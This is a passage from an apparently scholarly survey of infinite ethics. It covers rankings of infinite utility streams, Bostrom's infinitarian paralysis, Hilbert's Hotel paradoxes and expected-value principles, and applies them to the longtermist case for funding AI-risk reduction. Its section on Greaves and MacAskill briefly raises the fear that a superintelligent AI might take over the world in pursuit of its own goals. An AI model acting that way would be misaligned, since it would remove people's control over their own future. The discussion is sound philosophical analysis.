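Lauwers and Vallentyne describe another way to complete a ranking, which shows how arbitrary the result can be. When 1, 0, 1, 0, … is compared with 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the running total of the differences alternates between 1 and 0. One could stipulate that the odd-numbered times are decisive, which makes 1, 0, 1, 0, … better, or that the even-numbered times are, which makes the streams equally good. To rank every pair, one must stipulate which group is decisive for every way of dividing the times into two groups, and the stipulations must be consistent. Mathematicians call such a set of stipulations a free ultrafilter, and the proof that one exists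 again relies on the axiom of choice. Non-standard analysis, which Sobel recommended to Garcia and Nelson, uses the same device. Ord, who develops that approach, thinks it needs substantial further work before it can apply to a physically realistic universe.

Zame proved that this kind of obscurity is unavoidable. If a location's value can be any number from 0 to 1, nobody can explicitly define a complete ranking and prove from the standard axioms of mathematics that it satisfies Weak Pareto and finite anonymity. This is because such a ranking, considered as a set of pairs of streams, would be too irregular to have a size or a probability. The axiom of choice implies that such sets exist, but nobody can prove from the standard axioms that an explicitly defined set is one of them.

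Zame's theorem is easy to avoid when 0 and 1 are the only possible values, because Weak Pareto then requires only that the stream of all 1s rank above the stream of all 0s. A ranking can put the stream of 1s at the top and treat all other streams as equal. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (published in a journal in 2010), showed that a slightly stronger condition rules this out. If a stream must rank higher whenever it is better at infinitely many locations and worse at none, an explicit ranking that satisfies finite anonymity must again be incomplete.

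These theorems show that any explicit rule with the two properties must leave some pairs unranked. They do not show that these must be the pairs that Sum of Differences leaves unranked, and SBI2 already ranks some of those. Zame had also claimed that any ranking with finite anonymity leaves almost all pairs tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, refuted this with a complete ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and finite anonymity and gives two randomly drawn streams zero probability of being tied. Their construction uses the same kind of lemma as Svensson's, so it does not yield an explicit rule, and Zame's other theorems are unaffected.

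Whether a ranking can meet these conditions also depends on which values a location can have. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) show that a ranking that gives each stream a numerical score can satisfy finite anonymity and Weak Pareto if and only if the possible values include no subset with the same order as the positive and negative whole numbers. Talent on the infinite soccer team has this order. Without such a subset, the score can even be unaffected by infinite rearrangements. For example, if the values are whole numbers from zero up, each stream can be scored by its lowest value. That score rises whenever every location improves, and no rearrangement changes it. But it is useless to a utilitarian, because it ignores any benefit that does not raise the lowest value.

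## Bostrom's criticism and the longtermist case for work on AI

Nelson's argument concerned an endless future, and Bostrom's "Infinite Ethics" raises a similar problem for a universe that is infinite in space. Bostrom calls a world "canonically infinite" if infinitely many locations are good by at least some fixed amount and infinitely many others are bad by at least that amount. He thinks ours is probably such a world, because cosmology suggests that there are infinitely many planets, and therefore infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. The total value of such a world is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. A human action can add or remove only a finite amount, so it makes no difference to the total. Causing a famine would therefore be morally equivalent to ending world hunger, a result Bostrom calls "infinitarian paralysis".

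Doubts about the cosmology do not remove the problem, because a utilitarian who maximises expected value must consider every possibility with a positive probability. If the total is undefined in one of them, the expected total is undefined too. Average utilitarianism has the same problem, since no finite change affects an average over infinitely many people.

On Vallentyne and Kagan's approach, an action that saves one life and changes nothing else makes the world better even if the totals are undefined. Bostrom objects that their principles either cover too few choices or conflict with utilitarian ideas, and that they cannot deal with uncertainty.

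### Hilbert's Hotel

Imagine a hotel with infinitely many rooms and one guest in each. A happy guest counts as 1 and an unhappy guest as 0. Compare two arrangements, in order of room number:

- 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …
- 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …

If the rooms are the locations, SBI2, the principle for locations with a natural order, ranks the first arrangement higher, because it puts more happy guests in every long enough stretch of rooms. But the guests can turn the second arrangement into the first by changing rooms. The happy guests in rooms 1, 4, 7, 10, … move to rooms 1, 2, 4, 5, …, and the unhappy ones fill rooms 3, 6, 9, … Everyone still has a room, and nobody's well-being has changed. SBI2 therefore implies that a world can improve without getting better for anyone.

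A utilitarian can avoid this by treating the guests as the locations. Every difference is then zero, so the two arrangements are equally good. But people arguably have no natural order, so only the weaker SBI1 applies, which leaves many more pairs unranked. Bostrom allows that defenders of some additive theories could accept the verdict about the rooms as a fairly minor concession, since their theories could still give every person equal status and add up values as usual in finite worlds.

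Even SBI2 leaves gaps. In one of Bostrom's examples, an infinite series of locations is followed by a second infinite series that runs up to a last location:

- 2, 2, 2, 2, …, …, 1, 1, 1, 1
- 1, 1, 1, 1, …, …, 1, 2, 1, 1

The first world is better at infinitely many locations and worse at only one, but SBI2 does not rank it higher, because no bounded region around that one location reaches the first series. SBI1, which ignores the order, does rank the first world higher, because infinite gains outweigh a loss of one unit. Any explicit rule that satisfies Weak Pareto and finite anonymity will still leave some pairs of worlds unranked, but this matters in practice only if real choices involve such pairs.

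### Adding probabilities

Bostrom's remaining objection would apply even to a complete ranking. A ranking tells us which of two worlds is better but not by how much, and people who are unsure what their actions will lead to seem to need both. Consider two options:

- **A** gives 2 at every location.
- **B** gives 3 at every location with probability p, and 1 at every location otherwise.

The world of 3s is better than the world of 2s, which is better than the world of 1s. But this order is the same whether p is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, so we cannot use it to determine when B is the better choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from a person's preferences between gambles, but Bostrom points out that their method requires a ranking of gambles, which we do not have here.

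But the value at each location is an ordinary number, so we can average those first. Under B, the expected value at each location is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Under A, it is 2. So B has the higher expected value everywhere if p is more than 1/2, and A does if p is less than 1/2. We can then compare the two sets of expected values as if they were worlds, and Weak Pareto is enough to rank them.

Frank Arntzenius proposed a criterion of this kind in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity* (2014). Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, notes that Bostrom had himself described a method with the same effect, using non-standard analysis, though without explicitly endorsing it. (Arntzenius's criterion applies only if the differences in expected value have a finite sum. Here they add up to infinity, so the verdict on A and B relies on Wilkinson's slightly broader version.)

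The method also settles the example that Bostrom used to make the objection. One option gives 1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 10, 7, 8, 13, … for certain. The other gives 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, … with probability p and 1, 1, 1, … otherwise. The certain option is better for every p below 1. Even if p is 99 per cent, the gamble has the lower expected value at every location after the 298th. The values in the gamble's better outcome grow without limit, so a 1 per cent chance of getting only 1 instead lowers the expected value by more and more.

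But taking expected values by location can conflict with statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out better in every possible state of the world. Wilkinson discovered the conflict, and Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, give a simpler example. The owner of an infinite hotel can make the guests happy in two ways:

- **Equal and Risky**: The owner flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the kth flip, every guest gets 2^k units of happiness.
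- **Unequal and Safe**: The guest in room n gets 2^n units for certain.

For each guest, the expected value of Equal and Risky is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, which is infinite, while Unequal and Safe gives a finite amount. Equal and Risky is therefore better when comparing location by location. If the coin first lands heads on the third flip, however, Equal and Risky gives everyone 8 units, and Unequal and Safe gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, … The first two guests do worse under Unequal and Safe, by 10 units in total, but everyone from the fourth room on does better by at least 8 units. Unequal and Safe therefore has the better outcome, as it does whichever flip is the first to land heads.

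The conflict arises even when the amount of happiness each person can get is limited. In another of Hong and Russell's cases, nobody can get more than one cake. Two lotteries give each person exactly the same chance of a cake, yet one of them gives out more cakes however the coins land. Wilkinson responds by keeping statewise dominance and using expected differences between outcomes instead of expected values at locations.

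The choice between A and B does not raise this problem, because neither option is better in both states. So rankings of worlds can be combined with probabilities in some cases, contrary to what Bostrom suggested. But a general theory has to give up one of two very plausible principles.

### The case for reducing AI risk

Longtermism is the view that the value of our present options depends mainly on their effects on the far future. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) apply it to artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every domain. They fear that such a system might take over the world in pursuit of its own goals, or that an authoritarian state might use it to dominate the world and make its ideology permanent. Either situation could last as long as civilisation does, so a small change in its probability now could matter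 for a very long time. A later version of the paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025).

In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1 per cent or more over the coming century. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of these catastrophes, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the expected number of future beings is 10^24, each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. With a more cautious 10^14, the figure is 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives for $100 spent on bednets against malaria. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI estimates, and that the argument depends on how neglected the problem is.

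Longtermists also hope to influence what the future is like if humanity survives. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) contrasts this aim with the prevailing focus on preventing extinction and AI takeover. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have lasting effects on the course of the future.

The calculation about AI multiplies a change in probability by a number of lives. But in a canonically infinite universe, total utility is undefined whether or not those 10^24 lives exist, so a utilitarian who compares totals cannot say that preventing the catastrophe would be better.

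### If our effects are finite

Tarsney and Wilkinson restore the calculation by extending Sum of Differences to prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with probabilities. For every location and every level of value, we subtract the probability of that level under the second prospect from its probability under the first, then multiply the difference by the level of value. If the sum of these products is positive whatever order we add them in, the first prospect is better.

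Suppose that a fair coin decides the outcome under each of two prospects:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Every later location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prospect, heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| First prospect, tails | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second prospect, heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second prospect, tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From the fourth location on, both prospects give an even chance of 1 or 0, so all the differences in probability are zero. At the first three locations, the expected values are 2, 1 and 0 under the first prospect and 1, 0 and 1 under the second. The totals are 3 and 2, so the first prospect is better.

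The later locations would also drop out if the second prospect gave them 1 on tails instead of heads. The choice would then affect what happens at infinitely many locations, but not the probabilities there. This matters because our actions may have endless effects that nobody can predict. According to some cosmological models, random fluctuations will keep producing conscious brains long after stars and ordinary life have disappeared. What we do now might affect which brains appear, but we have no evidence that one option makes any particular brain more likely than another option does.

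The effects we can predict seem finite, since influences travel no faster than light and life as we know it will eventually end. If so, we can ignore the rest of the universe, and Greaves and MacAskill's calculation still holds.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Eternal futures and finite agency*, objects to the idea of an "affectable" part of the universe, questioning how anyone can affect the future if it exists in the same way as the present. But the principle only compares what would probably happen if we chose each option, and that comparison makes sense even if the future already exists.

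David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argue that the value at stake in our decisions is finite unless current physics is wrong in fundamental ways. Tarsney and Wilkinson agree that infinite predictable effects are unlikely but do not think we can rule them out. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or build computers that perform infinitely many operations in a finite time and simulate infinitely many minds. Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive also makes these possibilities slightly more likely. Work on AI risk probably has this effect, though the choice of what to eat for breakfast may not.

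Even without exotic technology, infinite effects might arise if an infinite universe contains infinitely many near-copies of each of us. According to evidential decision theory, a choice matters partly because it is evidence about other things, including what those copies choose.

### If they are infinite

Some infinite effects are easy to evaluate. Suppose that an action raises the probability that an infinite population will exist from 50 to 51 per cent, and that every life in it would be worth 1. Under Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle, each possible person contributes a gain of 0.01. The gains add up to infinity, so they outweigh any finite benefit elsewhere. An effect like this would strengthen the case for preventing an AI catastrophe.

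But the principle does not rank every clear improvement. Suppose the chance of an infinite population with lives worth 2 rises from 5 to 5.1 per cent, while the chance of the same people having lives worth 1 falls from 5 to 4.9 per cent. The comparison then contains infinitely many positive terms from the higher chance of lives worth 2 and infinitely many negative terms from the lower chance of lives worth 1. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring every value from a baseline of 1, so lives worth 1 count as zero and only the positive terms remain.

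The principle cannot rank options A and B from earlier under any baseline, even if p is 99 per cent. Moving from A to B makes both 3s and 1s more likely and 2s less likely, so there are always infinitely many positive terms and infinitely many negative ones. Tarsney and Wilkinson deliberately left such options unranked because they wanted a principle compatible with both expected values by location and statewise dominance.

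The most serious difficulty for longtermists arises when the infinite population would include good and bad lives: 1, −1, 1, −1, … If the probability of this population rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the changes in expected value are 0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01, … Their sum depends on the order in which we add them, so the principle does not rank the two prospects. The same would be true if the population had a million good lives for every bad one, because there would still be infinitely many of each. The principle therefore cannot rank an endless future in which a fixed share of lives go badly above extinction, and such a future is not far-fetched.

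An order of locations helps with some mixtures of good and bad values, but not with this one. If the values belong to successive times, the running total is 1, 0, 1, 0, … It keeps returning to zero, so PMU* does not favour the population's existence either. PMU* would favour its existence if there were a million good times for every bad one, because the running total would then grow without limit.

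Lasting changes in values can cause the same trouble. Tarsney and Wilkinson imagine that present choices affect whether future societies will be averse to inequality, and compare two distributions of welfare:

- 2, 6, 2, 6, …
- 3, 4, 3, 4, …

Suppose an action raises the probability of the more unequal distribution from 50 to 51 per cent and lowers the probability of the other by the same amount. The more unequal distribution is worse than the other by 1 at infinitely many locations and better by 2 at infinitely many others. Sum of Differences therefore does not rank the two distributions, so the principle for prospects does not rank the action.

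Vallentyne's 1993 rule, PMU*, ranks this pair if the locations are successive times, though Tarsney and Wilkinson do not apply it here. The stream of 2s and 6s has running totals of 2, 8, 10, 16, 18, 24, …, and the other stream has 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 21, …. The totals are equal at the third time, and the stream of 2s and 6s is ahead from the fourth time on, so it is better by PMU*. It is also better if we first take expected values at each time, because the change in probability multiplies every difference by 0.01.

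This verdict is not available if the locations are people, for example, if half the population had lives worth 2 and the other half had lives worth 6. Cain's headache case showed that adding up welfare by times can be misleading when people are what matters. So whether longtermists can evaluate a lasting change in society's values may depend on what the locations are, which is an old dispute.

### Giving up totalism

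Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that infinite value will either leave the total utilitarian's case for longtermism intact, and probably strengthen it, or undermine it by making a great many real options incomparable. They think no one can yet say which. They expect many people to give up total utilitarianism if its most plausible versions imply widespread incomparability.

One alternative is to discount the future, as economists do. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit a thousand years from now has about 1/23,000 of its full weight, and most of the case for longtermism disappears. Discounting over time would still leave infinitely many people elsewhere in space in the calculation, so it might have to be combined with discounting over distance.

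Another option is to ignore very small probabilities, such as the chance that our descendants will create new universes. But this could also exclude much ordinary longtermist giving, since on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one in a trillion. Many theories that ignore small probabilities also face Hong and Russell's paradox.

People could also reject the impartial value of outcomes altogether, or count only those who will exist whatever we choose. Tarsney and Wilkinson find all these alternatives less plausible than some extension of total utilitarianism, though they grant that the problems of infinite value give some support to views less favourable to longtermism.

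Showing that every possible future is finite would not be enough either. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution that expected value theory cannot evaluate, even with several of the extensions philosophers have proposed. A stronger extension can evaluate it, so impartial and additive theories may survive this problem too.

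In *On infinite ethics* (2022), Joe Carlsmith agrees that infinite ethics challenges principles behind common arguments for longtermism, and thinks the hardest problem is how to value lotteries over infinite outcomes. He tentatively advises making sure that our civilisation becomes wiser and technologically mature, so that people who understand these questions better can act on the answers. Preventing an AI takeover would fit that aim. However, the advice assumes that reaching such a civilisation is better than failing to reach it. A civilisation with that much power might create infinitely many good and bad lives, and Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle cannot evaluate a change that makes such a population more likely.
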